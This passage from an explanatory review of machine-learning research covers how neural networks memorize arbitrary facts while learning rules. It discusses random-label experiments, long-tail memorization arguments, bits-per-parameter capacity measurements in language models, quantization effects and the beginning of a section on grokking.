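The equations also determine V̂ from the data, the kernel and λ. If μ⋆ is above zero, the last term grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so the learner recalls every fact. A linear learner has μ⋆ = 0 and lacks this term. Raising λ reduces the influence of each label, so the learner recalls fewer facts, but up to a point it gets better at the rule because the random labels distort its answers less.

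The table shows the formulas' results for ε = 0.1 and α = 2/(1 − ε) when the loss is the squared difference between output and label. These values give about 2.2 examples per input dimension, two of which follow the rule. With so few examples, even the best possible learner has a rule error of 0.2008. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and erf is a smooth S-shaped alternative.

| Learner | μ₁/μ⋆ | Rule error, λ near zero | Facts wrong, λ near zero | Rule error, best λ for the rule | Facts wrong, best λ for the rule |
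|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | μ⋆ = 0 | 22.9% | 19.6% | 20.8% | 24.4% |
| Erf kernel | 3.25 | 22.1% | 0% | 20.8% | 16.7% |
| ReLU kernel | 1.66 | 21.2% | 0% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Best-balanced kernel | 1.03 | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |

The linear learner gets many facts wrong at either setting. With another common loss, the hinge loss, it can recall every fact in this example, but only by getting worse at the rule. The ReLU kernel does both tasks nearly as well as it could do either alone.

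The balanced kernel works because storage can take over the job of regularization. With the squared loss, λ and μ⋆² affect the rule error only through their sum, and the best value of that sum is

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² × (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

If μ⋆² alone equals the right-hand side, the best λ is zero. The memory slots fit the random labels, and the part of the learner that handles the rule behaves as if it were regularized. If μ⋆² is smaller, the learner needs some explicit regularization to reach its best rule error, and it forgets some facts as a result. If μ⋆² is larger, it recalls every fact but cannot reach that rule error. With the hinge loss, the ReLU kernel's best rule error is lower, at 20.3%, but no kernel reaches the lowest possible rule error for that loss while recalling every fact.

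More parameters and more data help in different ways. Farné and colleagues found that a network of finite width recalls every fact only once its random layer is wide enough, and that wider networks are better at recalling facts and learning the rule together. More data reduce the error on the rule, but slowly. With the squared loss and any share of random facts, a kernel method eventually needs four times as many examples to halve this error, while the best possible learner needs only twice as many. Whether any network can match that faster rate and still recall every fact is an open question.

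### Images and trained networks

In all of these calculations, the first layer is fixed. To study networks that learn their own features, Farné and colleagues used photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, while each car received a random label. Of the 6,144 training images, 1,228 were cars. They tested the rule on 2,000 new pictures of cats and dogs.

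They trained each network without regularization, froze everything except its last layer, and then refitted that layer with many values of λ. This shows how easily a linear readout can recover the rule and the facts from the network's learned features. With a random, untrained two-layer network, the readout that did best on new cats and dogs got a substantial share of the car labels wrong. Training the two layers improved both results, but some of the trade-off remained. In a four-layer network with a matching number of parameters, the readout that did best on new animals still got every car label right.

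Parameter count cannot explain the difference between the two trained networks, but Farné and colleagues do not claim that depth alone does. The task may also have been easier than learning irregular verbs, because the cars look nothing like cats or dogs and a network can detect from the picture that the animal rule does not apply. In the mathematical model, nothing about an input shows whether its label came from the rule or a coin flip.

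The formulas assume Gaussian inputs, a linear rule and fixed features. They are not exact for photographs, even with fixed kernels. Under the formulas, two kernels with the same μ₁ and μ⋆ should perform identically. On the CIFAR-10 task they did not, although the general trade-off remained.

Real exceptions are also less random than coin tosses. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) call the past tense "quasiregular" because some irregular verbs, such as "kept", are closer to the main pattern than others, such as "went". Exceptions can also have patterns of their own. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026), a study of Japanese verbs, classes 157 verbs as irregular. Of these, 119 belong to one subtype, 37 belong to another, and only one stands alone. A network that learns such a subtype has less to store than the Rules-and-Facts model would suggest, and it may get some exceptions right that it has never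 seen. Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network, for example, produced "wept" and "clung" among its answers for verbs outside its training data.

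## Experiments with random labels

The Rules-and-Facts model mixes random labels with a rule. Earlier experiments on real images used only random labels, to test how much a network can memorize. The experimenter replaces each photograph's label with one drawn at random, then trains a network as usual. A picture of a frog may now be labelled "truck", and no other picture helps to predict that label. Any training accuracy above the level of guessing must therefore come from memorization, and accuracy on new pictures cannot be better than guessing.

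### Standard networks can fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports this test on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. The network designs and training settings were the same for true and random labels. The table gives the results without explicit regularization.

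| Network | Data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 50.5% |
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | Random | 99.3% | 10.6% |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | True | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | Random | 95.2% | 0.1% |

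Training on random labels took only slightly longer than training on the true labels, and the networks could also fit pictures made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fit every label. The networks' test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, towards the 90% expected from guessing, so they were using whatever pattern remained.

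The random labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each drawn from ten classes, contain about 166,000 bits of information. The small Inception network that memorized them had 1.65 million parameters, so it stored only about 0.1 bits per parameter. Measuring the most a network can store requires far more random data.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a very simple network can fit any set of labels. The network multiplies each picture's numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, so that every picture becomes a point on a line. It has one hidden unit per picture, which outputs zero to the left of some threshold and rises steadily to the right of it. The thresholds alternate with the points, so the leftmost picture activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. One can then choose the output weights in order, each correcting the answer for one more picture without changing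 the answers for those to its left. For n pictures of d numbers each, this takes 2n + d parameters, or 102,352 for CIFAR-10 pictures cropped to 28 by 28 pixels. The proof establishes only that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training was able to find some in the experiments.

These results undercut the usual explanations of why networks generalize. Statistical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test error using measures of how flexible a learner is. One measure, Rademacher complexity, is how closely, on average, the best-fitting model in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1. The test error is at most the training error plus this number and a small correction. A class that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1, so the bound allows a test error of 100%. Another measure, uniform stability, is how much a learner's output can change when one training example changes,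 and it does not depend on the labels. The small Inception network had a gap of 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, and no measure that ignores the labels can account for both.

Regularization did not explain the difference either. Even with a penalty on large weights and dropout, which switches off random units during training, Inception V3 fit 91% of the random labels assigned to ImageNet images. With true labels, removing all explicit regularization lowered its test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above guessing.

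The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* notes that the older bounds are still true but too loose to explain what networks do. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that training is not limited to producing simple functions, because the networks fit the random labels. An explanation therefore has to show why a learner that can fit anything still finds the pattern when there is one.

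### Patterns come before noise

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found evidence on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that networks do not memorize real data by brute force, even though they memorize random data that way. The researchers trained a network from each of 100 random starting points for a single pass over the data. On real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, whereas a learner that stored every example separately would have no easy examples. On random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty.

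They then randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on held-out pictures with true labels peaked before the network had fit its training set, then fell as it fit the random labels. Further training removed errors on the memorized labels but added errors in applying the rule. Rumelhart and McClelland's small network had also learned its rule before the exception. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the same reason for this order: more examples push the weights towards a shared pattern than towards any one random label.

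As the networks went from learning patterns to fitting noise, the functions they computed became more complicated. Arpit and colleagues counted the pictures for which a change too small to notice could alter the network's answer, and this number rose sharply. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar difference in the weights. The inner layers had much higher rank with random labels than with true labels, where they responded to only a few independent combinations of their inputs.

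Arpit and colleagues also found that some kinds of regularization, especially dropout, could hinder networks from fitting random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. They concluded that a measure of capacity that ignores the data is unlikely to explain why networks generalize, because how much a network memorizes depends partly on the data.

### Why rare examples may be worth memorizing

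Networks also fit odd and mislabelled pictures in ordinary data. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this can be necessary for the best test accuracy. The argument treats each class as a mixture of small groups, such as pictures of different bird species in different settings. If the group sizes have a long tail, many groups contribute just one picture to the training set, and a learner may be unable to label a group correctly until it has seen a member. Some of these single pictures belong to groups common enough to appear again in the test set, while others are outliers that almost certainly will not. The learner cannot tell which kind it has from one picture, so it has to memorize the outliers too in order to do well on the groups that reappear.

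Feldman's bound puts a price on each singleton that the learner fails to fit:

expected test error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a group, and E is an average over the possible frequencies. The chance that a group appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the groups that appear once.

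Suppose 50,000 training examples are drawn from 50,000 groups, and the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A learner that guessed the singletons' labels among ten equally common classes would get nine-tenths of them wrong. Its test error would be 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, above the lowest possible error of about 15%.

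The argument also applies to wrong labels, as long as the label a learner sees is still the one most likely to be right. If a mislabelled picture belongs to a common group, the learner can infer the correct label from the other members, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm. Not memorizing also adds negligible error if few groups have frequencies near 1/n.

### Estimating what each example contributes

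Feldman defined the memorization score of a training example with input x and label y as a difference between two probabilities:

score = P(correct on x after training on all the data) − P(correct on x after training on all the data except this example)

A score near 1 means the network classifies a picture correctly only if it was trained on that picture. Measuring the scores directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For each picture, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. They also used these networks to estimate the influence of each training picture on each test picture.

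About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. That difference is modest, but the results for individual pictures on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, are stronger evidence. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training picture raised accuracy on one test picture by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test pictures, and 774 of these depended this strongly on only one training picture. Removing the training pictures in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss was on the 888 test pictures, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

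Some of this benefit is an artefact of how the collections were assembled. Fewer than a fifth of the pairs had an influence above 0.4, and almost all of these were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Most of the remaining pairs looked very similar but came from different series.

Later tests gave mixed results. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found on three text tasks that removing the most memorized examples did more harm than removing random ones. But *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), which estimated influence differently, found on ImageNet that removing the examples with the least influence on themselves did more harm than removing those with the most. The ImageNet result is hard to reconcile with Feldman and Zhang's suggestion that most easy examples add nothing.

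In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) suppressed memorization instead of removing examples. They trained an image network on true ImageNet labels and attached an extra output layer that learned to predict a random label for each picture. By the end of training, this layer correctly predicted about 70% of the random labels, each chosen from 100,000 possible labels, so the network's internal representation still distinguished many individual pictures.

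Adding a penalty that made the random labels harder to read from the network raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. Accuracy fell on CIFAR-100, and the penalty did not help on small subsets of ImageNet. In a version of ImageNet where some classes have few pictures, the network with the penalty could no longer recognize those classes. This fits Feldman's argument, because memorization should matter most where examples are scarce. The penalty on the last layer shifted some memorization to earlier layers, and penalizing every layer did not improve accuracy.

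### Confident answers that depend on the starting point

A network that has memorized random labels still gives an answer for any new picture. If it gave the label of the most similar training picture, and all networks judged similarity the same way, then separately trained networks would agree. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested this with three versions of CIFAR-10: one with true labels, one with random labels and one with random pixels. For each version, they trained 20 networks on the same data from different random starting parameters.

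With true labels, the networks disagreed little about new pictures. With random labels, they converged on the same answers for the training pictures, but on new pictures they grew more confident and disagreed more as training continued. On new random-pixel images, they disagreed about as much as if each had picked its answer independently at random. On natural pictures with random labels, they disagreed somewhat less than that. Disagreement among the 20 networks showed that their answers had no basis, even when they were highly confident. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) had already concluded that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize".

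Attri and Guth also trained networks of different widths on between 3,125 and 50,000 pictures. The width needed to fit the training set within 100 passes grew roughly as a power of the number of pictures. With fixed training settings, the exponent was 0.2–0.4 for true labels, about 0.4 for random labels and 0.5–0.7 for random pixels. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so an exponent of 0.5 means that the parameters grow in proportion to the data, as expected from counting the bits needed to store arbitrary facts. At 0.4, twice as many random labels need about 1.7 times as many parameters. Because training was limited to 100 passes, these exponents reflect how fast the networks learn as well as how much they can store.

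Their most surprising result concerns that speed. If a network stored each label independently, the number of times it had to see a picture would not depend on how many other pictures there were. If the pictures competed for space, the number would rise. Instead it fell. For networks of one width, the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy followed

t₉₅(n) = a + b/n

where n is the number of pictures. The limit a was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while b was between 72,000 and 78,000 for all three. The table shows what the formula gives with b = 75,000.

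| Data | 3,125 pictures | 12,500 pictures | 50,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 34 passes | 16 passes | 12 passes |
| Random labels | 59 passes | 41 passes | 36 passes |
| Random pixels | 53 passes | 35 passes | 31 passes |

Training on unrelated pictures thus reduced the number of times each picture had to be shown, though larger sets still took more training in total. Each update used 108 pictures, so the formula amounts to about 700 updates for a set of any size, plus a number that grows with the size of the set. This may mean that a network needs some initial training before it can store much, whatever the data.

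Attri and Guth do not identify the mechanism, and their other training settings complicate this reading. When they increased the batch size and the learning rate along with the number of images, the number of updates per pass stayed constant. Random labels still needed fewer presentations in larger sets, perhaps because the higher learning rate shortened the initial phase. With random pixels, the benefit disappeared at larger sizes, and the networks did not finish memorizing sets of 12,500 or more images in 100 passes. Arpit and colleagues, using networks of a different design, had found that memorizing noise took more passes as the dataset grew. Attri and Guth trained only one network for each combination of settings and offer the formula as a description of their data, not as a general law.

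### From random labels to natural facts

A random label, like a stranger's birthday, cannot be inferred from a pattern, so these experiments show that networks can store arbitrary associations and that further training can remove the remaining errors. It is not known whether the speed-up in larger datasets extends to facts in language models.

Natural facts differ from random labels in ways that could limit the comparison. Two similar pictures of frogs may have different random labels, so the network has to separate them despite their resemblance, whereas a birthday contradicts no rule. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, networks began to fit random pixels sooner than random labels on natural pictures, possibly because random images are easier to tell apart. The networks also saw every picture equally often and only had to label those same pictures. A fact may appear once or thousands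 of times in a language model's training text, and users may ask about it in different words.

Networks trained on random labels learn more than the labels themselves. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that initial training on random labels could help or hurt later training on new pictures, so the networks had learned something about the pictures. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined language models that had memorized wrong answers to some reasoning questions. When the experimenters erased the intermediate result needed for a correct answer, the models also became much worse at reproducing the memorized wrong answers. The models had therefore stored the wrong answers in a way that relied on the general procedure for computing correct ones.

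The benefit that Feldman and Zhang measured does not apply directly to arbitrary facts. Memorizing a picture of a rare bird helps a model recognize other pictures of that bird, but memorizing one stranger's birthday does not help it predict another's. Stored facts may still be useful in combination. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them.

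## Experiments that measure storage in bits per parameter

CIFAR-10's random labels contained too little information to reach the capacity of the network that memorized them. To measure a language model's capacity, experimenters generate data with a known information content, train models on increasing amounts of it, and calculate how many bits each model has stored. The best-known results are about 2 bits per parameter for facts in English sentences and about 3.6 for random strings. Later experiments have found values from 0.5 to almost 4.

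### Facts about invented people

For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. A program chose each name from 160 million possibilities and gave the person a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. Sentence templates turned these choices into English. The six attributes have about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so each person's attributes carry 47.6 bits of information.

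Allen-Zhu and Li calculated what a model had learned from its loss on the names and attributes alone, because the wording around them is not knowledge about anyone. For N people and P parameters,

bits per parameter = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (log₂ S₀ − attribute loss)] / P

Here N₀ is the number of possible names, S₀ is the number of possible attribute combinations, and the losses are in bits per person. A model that gives every combination equal probability has an attribute loss of 47.6 bits and is credited with none, while a model that predicts every attribute perfectly is credited with all 47.6. Narrowing a birth city from 200 candidates to two adds 6.6 bits of partial credit. Even a perfect model cannot predict whose biography comes next, so with N people its name loss is log₂ N, and it is credited with log₂(N₀/N) bits per name. For a million people, that is 7.3 bits per name, and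 names and attributes together total about 55 million bits.

The models were versions of GPT-2 with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. After training on each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. When the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned almost everything. A million biographies would therefore need about 30 million parameters.

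A model with a low loss on the biographies may still be unable to answer questions about them, so Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models further on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. The models could use most of what they had stored, although accuracy fell by a factor of 1.2 in models at the capacity limit. This ability depended on the varied wording of the biographies. When every person had only one fixed text, capacity was only slightly lower, but Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that models trained on such texts could answer almost no questions.

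### Exposures, architecture and junk data

An exposure is one appearance of a fact in training, whatever the wording. Peak storage fell from about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact to about 1 with 100, so storing the same facts took twice as many parameters.

Architecture mattered mainly when training was short. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token separately. After 1,000 exposures, the newer LLaMA and Mistral stored about as much per parameter as GPT-2, and so did a GPT-2 without MLP layers. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much per parameter as LLaMA and Mistral, and removing its MLP layers reduced its capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the lower capacity of LLaMA and Mistral to their gated MLP layers, which are harder to train.

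They also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token. After 1,000 exposures, an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as this model did, counting all of the latter's parameters. The facts were therefore spread across parameters that were idle for most tokens.

Junk data had a much larger effect. In one experiment, an eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies and the rest from junk biographies of 100 million other people. After 100 exposures to the useful facts, the models had stored up to 20 times less about them than models trained without junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, they had stored 1.3 times less than models trained without junk had stored after 100. The junk slowed the learning of the useful facts. It cannot have filled the parameters, because the models learned almost nothing from it. With 200,000 useful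 people, for example, each junk person appeared only 0.2 times on average. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm.

When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the loss of capacity after 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. After 300 exposures, the models matched those trained with 100 exposures and no junk. Nothing in the training identified the token as a marker of useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that adding the source website's name to each page of real training data could work in the same way.

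### Random strings and unintended memorization

A model trained on biographies has to learn some English as well as the facts. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues separate these two kinds of learning. They use "generalization" for the information a model contains about the process that generates the data, and "unintended memorization" for the information it contains about a particular dataset. If X is the dataset, Θ̂ is the trained model and Θ is a reference model that represents the general process, then

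unintended memorization = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify the data to someone who has the reference model, and the second is the number needed if that person also has the trained model. Suppose a training text contains a random ten-digit phone number. The reference model may predict the English around the number, but it can do no better than chance on the digits, which take 33 bits to specify. If the trained model predicts all ten digits with certainty, those 33 bits are unintended memorization.

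Morris and colleagues estimate this difference from the number of bits arithmetic coding would use to encode each text with each model. The estimate is the reference model's number of bits minus the trained model's, or zero if the result is negative.

Random strings make the reference model unnecessary, because general knowledge cannot help compress them. A string of 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model can compress the string to 100 bits, it must have stored the other 604. When Morris and colleagues trained models on increasing numbers of random strings, the total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. The limit was 3.51 with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the size of each parameter raised capacity by only 9%.

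### Counting whole facts

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted facts instead of bits. Most of their facts came from a table of real companies and included founding dates, legal representatives and longitudes. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts of which a model could reproduce at least 95% exactly. With a fixed number of passes over the data, capacity grew in proportion to model size, up to 500 million parameters. With a fixed model size, it followed

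capacity = C* − a × e^(−b × passes)

where C* is the capacity after unlimited training and a and b are constants. Capacity approached C* after about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35, the models could hardly recall any facts accurately.

Lu and colleagues ran similar tests on Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts. They estimated that storing all of them would take 100 passes over the data and a model with a trillion parameters, not counting its embedding table (the numbers that represent each token). The estimate extends their line to a model more than 3,000 times larger than any they trained. It allows about 67 parameters per fact, which could hold 133 bits at 2 bits per parameter, but picking out one of 100 million possible answers takes only 27 bits. The estimate therefore probably reflects the limited number of passes and the requirement for exact answers, as well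 as limited storage space.

Also, not all of their facts were arbitrary. A model could sometimes give the longitude of a company that was not in its training data, because the company's name included its region.

### Why 2 and 3.6 can both be right

Every token in a random string carries the same amount of information, and every bit a model stores about the string counts toward its measured capacity. A biography is mostly ordinary English, which the model also has to learn but which the measurement leaves out.

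The two tests also require different kinds of recall. For a random string, a model only has to predict each token from the tokens before it, always in the same order, whereas for a birth date in a biography, it has to connect the date with a name in sentences whose order and wording change. The model can then use most of these biographical facts to answer questions, and this flexibility may take additional parameters. The length of training also differed, and neither study shows how much each difference contributes.

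The table applies the figures to a model with 7 billion parameters. The last column uses 8.5 bits per birthday and leaves out the bits needed to store names.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters | Birthdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 7 billion bits (0.9 gigabytes) | 0.8 billion |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 14 billion bits (1.75 gigabytes) | 1.6 billion |
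| Random strings | 3.6 | 25 billion bits (3.15 gigabytes) | 3.0 billion |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. That many bits is less than one bit per fact in Wikidata.

### Later measurements

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string test by training all 2.2 million parameters of a model. They measured 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the earlier 3.83. The measurement increased with training, from 3.04 after 16,000 steps to 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, when it was still rising slowly.

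On the same small model, LoRA adapters, a common type, stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per added parameter. Adapters on the MLP layers stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters with the same number of parameters on the attention layers.

Two other tests gave much lower figures. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers to give random labels to short inputs and measured about 0.785 bits per parameter. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits and measured between 0.5 and 1. They gave credit only for strings in which the model predicted at least 90% of the digits. Some strings were also much rarer than others, and in the longest runs the rarest appeared only about 40 times. In both studies, capacity still grew roughly in proportion to the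 number of parameters.

These two studies also help explain why larger models memorize faster. Song and Ye found that training time depended on f, the fraction of a model's estimated capacity that the data would fill:

passes needed ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 × f)

Data that would fill a tenth of the capacity took about 37 passes to memorize, while data that would fill half took about 3,100. Adding parameters lowers f, the fraction of capacity the same data would fill, so the model needs fewer passes even when a smaller one would have enough room. The formula is a fit to small transformers and only covers f up to about 0.5.

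Nguyen and colleagues found that practice also helps. In their 12-layer models, a string one-tenth as common as another needed only about a fifth as many presentations, probably because the model reached it later in training. To test this explanation, they replaced all the strings with new ones partway through. Accuracy dropped to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen at the start, and their largest one-layer model memorized some new strings after a single presentation. Attri and Guth had seen a similar speed-up in image networks. In transformers, at least, the speed-up does not require any pattern in the data. But the models forgot the original strings as they learned the new ones. Lu and colleagues had observed the same kind of forgetting in a model that learned company longitudes and then book authors. Its recall of the longitudes fell from 21% to zero.

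Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to a fixed number of bits per parameter in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They criticized earlier studies for training too briefly and tuning too few settings. They searched for the smallest transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, showing it each fact up to 40,000 times. As the number of facts grew from 45 to 49,920, the width the model needed grew only logarithmically.

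This result leaves out the embedding table. Every entity in these experiments had its own token, so the table grew with the data. The largest set contained about 700,000 bits, and the model that learned it had only 4,617 parameters outside the table. To store the set without the table, each of those parameters would have had to hold about 150 bits, several times more than the computer uses to represent one, so most of the information must have been in the table's roughly 316,000 parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters, they found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the larger sets, and the figure appeared to be levelling off.

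Another test kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of tokens by a factor of 48. The width the model needed rose from 6 to about 45, because other parameters had to store what the table no longer could.

Basareh and colleagues used facts that contained no English sentences, yet their result was close to 2 bits per parameter rather than 3.6. English wording may therefore explain little of the difference between the two best-known figures. But the study also required perfect recall, which gives a lower result than a measure that credits partial knowledge.

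Better tuning made a clearer difference for facts that follow from other facts. Lu and colleagues had found that storing a fact in both directions, such as from a company to its registration number and from the number to the company, took about as much room as storing two unrelated facts. Basareh and colleagues got a similar result for symmetric relations and for facts that follow from two others when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size. When they also tuned settings such as weight decay, the models needed less width for these structured facts than for random ones.

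### Storing parameters with fewer digits

Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. Allen-Zhu and Li found that reducing trained models from 16 bits per parameter to 8 had almost no effect on their knowledge, so a parameter could still hold 2 bits of knowledge in 8 bits of memory. With 4 bits of memory per parameter, capacity fell to 0.7 bits of knowledge. They suggested that models might do better if trained at the lower precision.

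In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested this idea on similar biographies. At 2.5 million parameters, models trained at 8, 4 and 3 bits kept 98%, 89% and 66% of the capacity of a 16-bit model. A ternary model, in which most parameters can take only three values, kept 36%. At 25 million parameters, with ten times as much to learn, the 8-bit, 4-bit, 3-bit and ternary models kept 93%, 58%, 32% and 9%.

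The larger ternary models first gained capacity and then appeared to lose most of it late in training. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar kept the learning rate high until the last tenth of training, final capacity was 2.7 times higher at 25 million parameters and 4.3 times higher at 50 million, so the drop in these models was not due to a storage limit.

Much of the apparent drop in capacity also came from a single attribute. The models could not predict birth months, and their predictions of the month became badly wrong while their other predictions hardly changed. Because the capacity formula adds up the losses on all six attributes, a confident error about the month can offset bits that the model still stores about the other five.

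Released models seem to tolerate 4-bit storage better than the models in these experiments. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) tested several released models after quantization to 8 and 4 bits. Factual recall generally fell, especially in smaller models, but never severely, and it occasionally improved. The released models may have had unused capacity, and the quantization methods also differed.

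### When the data exceed the capacity

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text, using a stronger model as the reference. As they added text, total unintended memorization grew until the model was full. Then it fell, and the model began to do better on text it had not seen.

Loss on new text fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. It rose as the information in the training data approached the model's capacity, and began to fall again once the data exceeded that capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each text separately has to use what the texts have in common.

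The abstract of the 2025 version said "grokking" begins at this point, but the 2026 conference version drops the word. Grokking usually means that a model generalizes long after it has fitted a fixed set of examples, whereas in these experiments the amount of data varies.

A network does not always have to fill its memory before it learns a pattern. In experiments by Arpit and colleagues, image networks learned patterns before they memorized noise, even though they had enough capacity for both. Some of Song and Ye's small transformers learned modular division, a form of arithmetic on remainders, without first memorizing the examples, although the models' estimated capacity was large enough to store every answer.

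Arbitrary facts share no pattern that a model could use once its capacity is full. Training on more text reduces coverage errors on these facts but may increase compression errors, as Wang and colleagues' bound describes.

### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the largest frontier models are hundreds or thousands of times bigger. Storage grew in proportion to parameter count over the tested range, which is good evidence that bigger models can store more, and Li found that released models with more parameters do recall more obscure facts. But these results do not show that a frontier model stores 2 bits of facts in each parameter, or that it has reached its capacity.

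Frontier models also have to learn much more than facts. When Lu and colleagues trained models on facts together with a language task, such as judging whether a review was positive, the models memorized fewer facts. No one has measured how a frontier model divides its capacity between facts and skills.

Researchers also don't know how much of the training text is arbitrary. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model in Morris and colleagues' example could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 of its 15 trillion training tokens. Whether this is enough to store the arbitrary facts depends on how much of the text the model can predict from general patterns and how often the facts repeat.

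The number of exposures needed to store a fact is also uncertain. The figure of 1,000 comes from models trained from scratch and filled to capacity. Tan and colleagues instead trained an adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, and hid random eight-digit numbers in the training data. The adapter stored on average 4.5 of each number's 26.4 bits after 3 exposures, 18.9 after 12, and 23.8 after 48. A pretrained model with spare capacity may therefore need far fewer than 1,000 exposures.

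Storage also depends on the type of training. In the same experiment, the adapter stored almost none of the hidden numbers when Tan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers that it produces itself. The model never guessed a hidden eight-digit number, so it never received a reward for one. More training of this kind would probably not teach a model an arbitrary fact that it had almost no chance of guessing.

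## Experiments on grokking, or delayed generalization

A network with enough capacity to store all its training examples may still learn the rule behind them, sometimes long after it has fitted every one. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this delay and named it in *Grokking*. More training computation can therefore reduce errors on rules without new data or extra parameters, but the improvement can't be predicted from training accuracy.

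### Filling in a table

Power and colleagues trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed value called the modulus, as hours do at 12. Five hours after 9 o'clock, for example, it is 2 o'clock. Most tables used the modulus 97. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it. It trained on a random share of the equations and had to fill in the rest.

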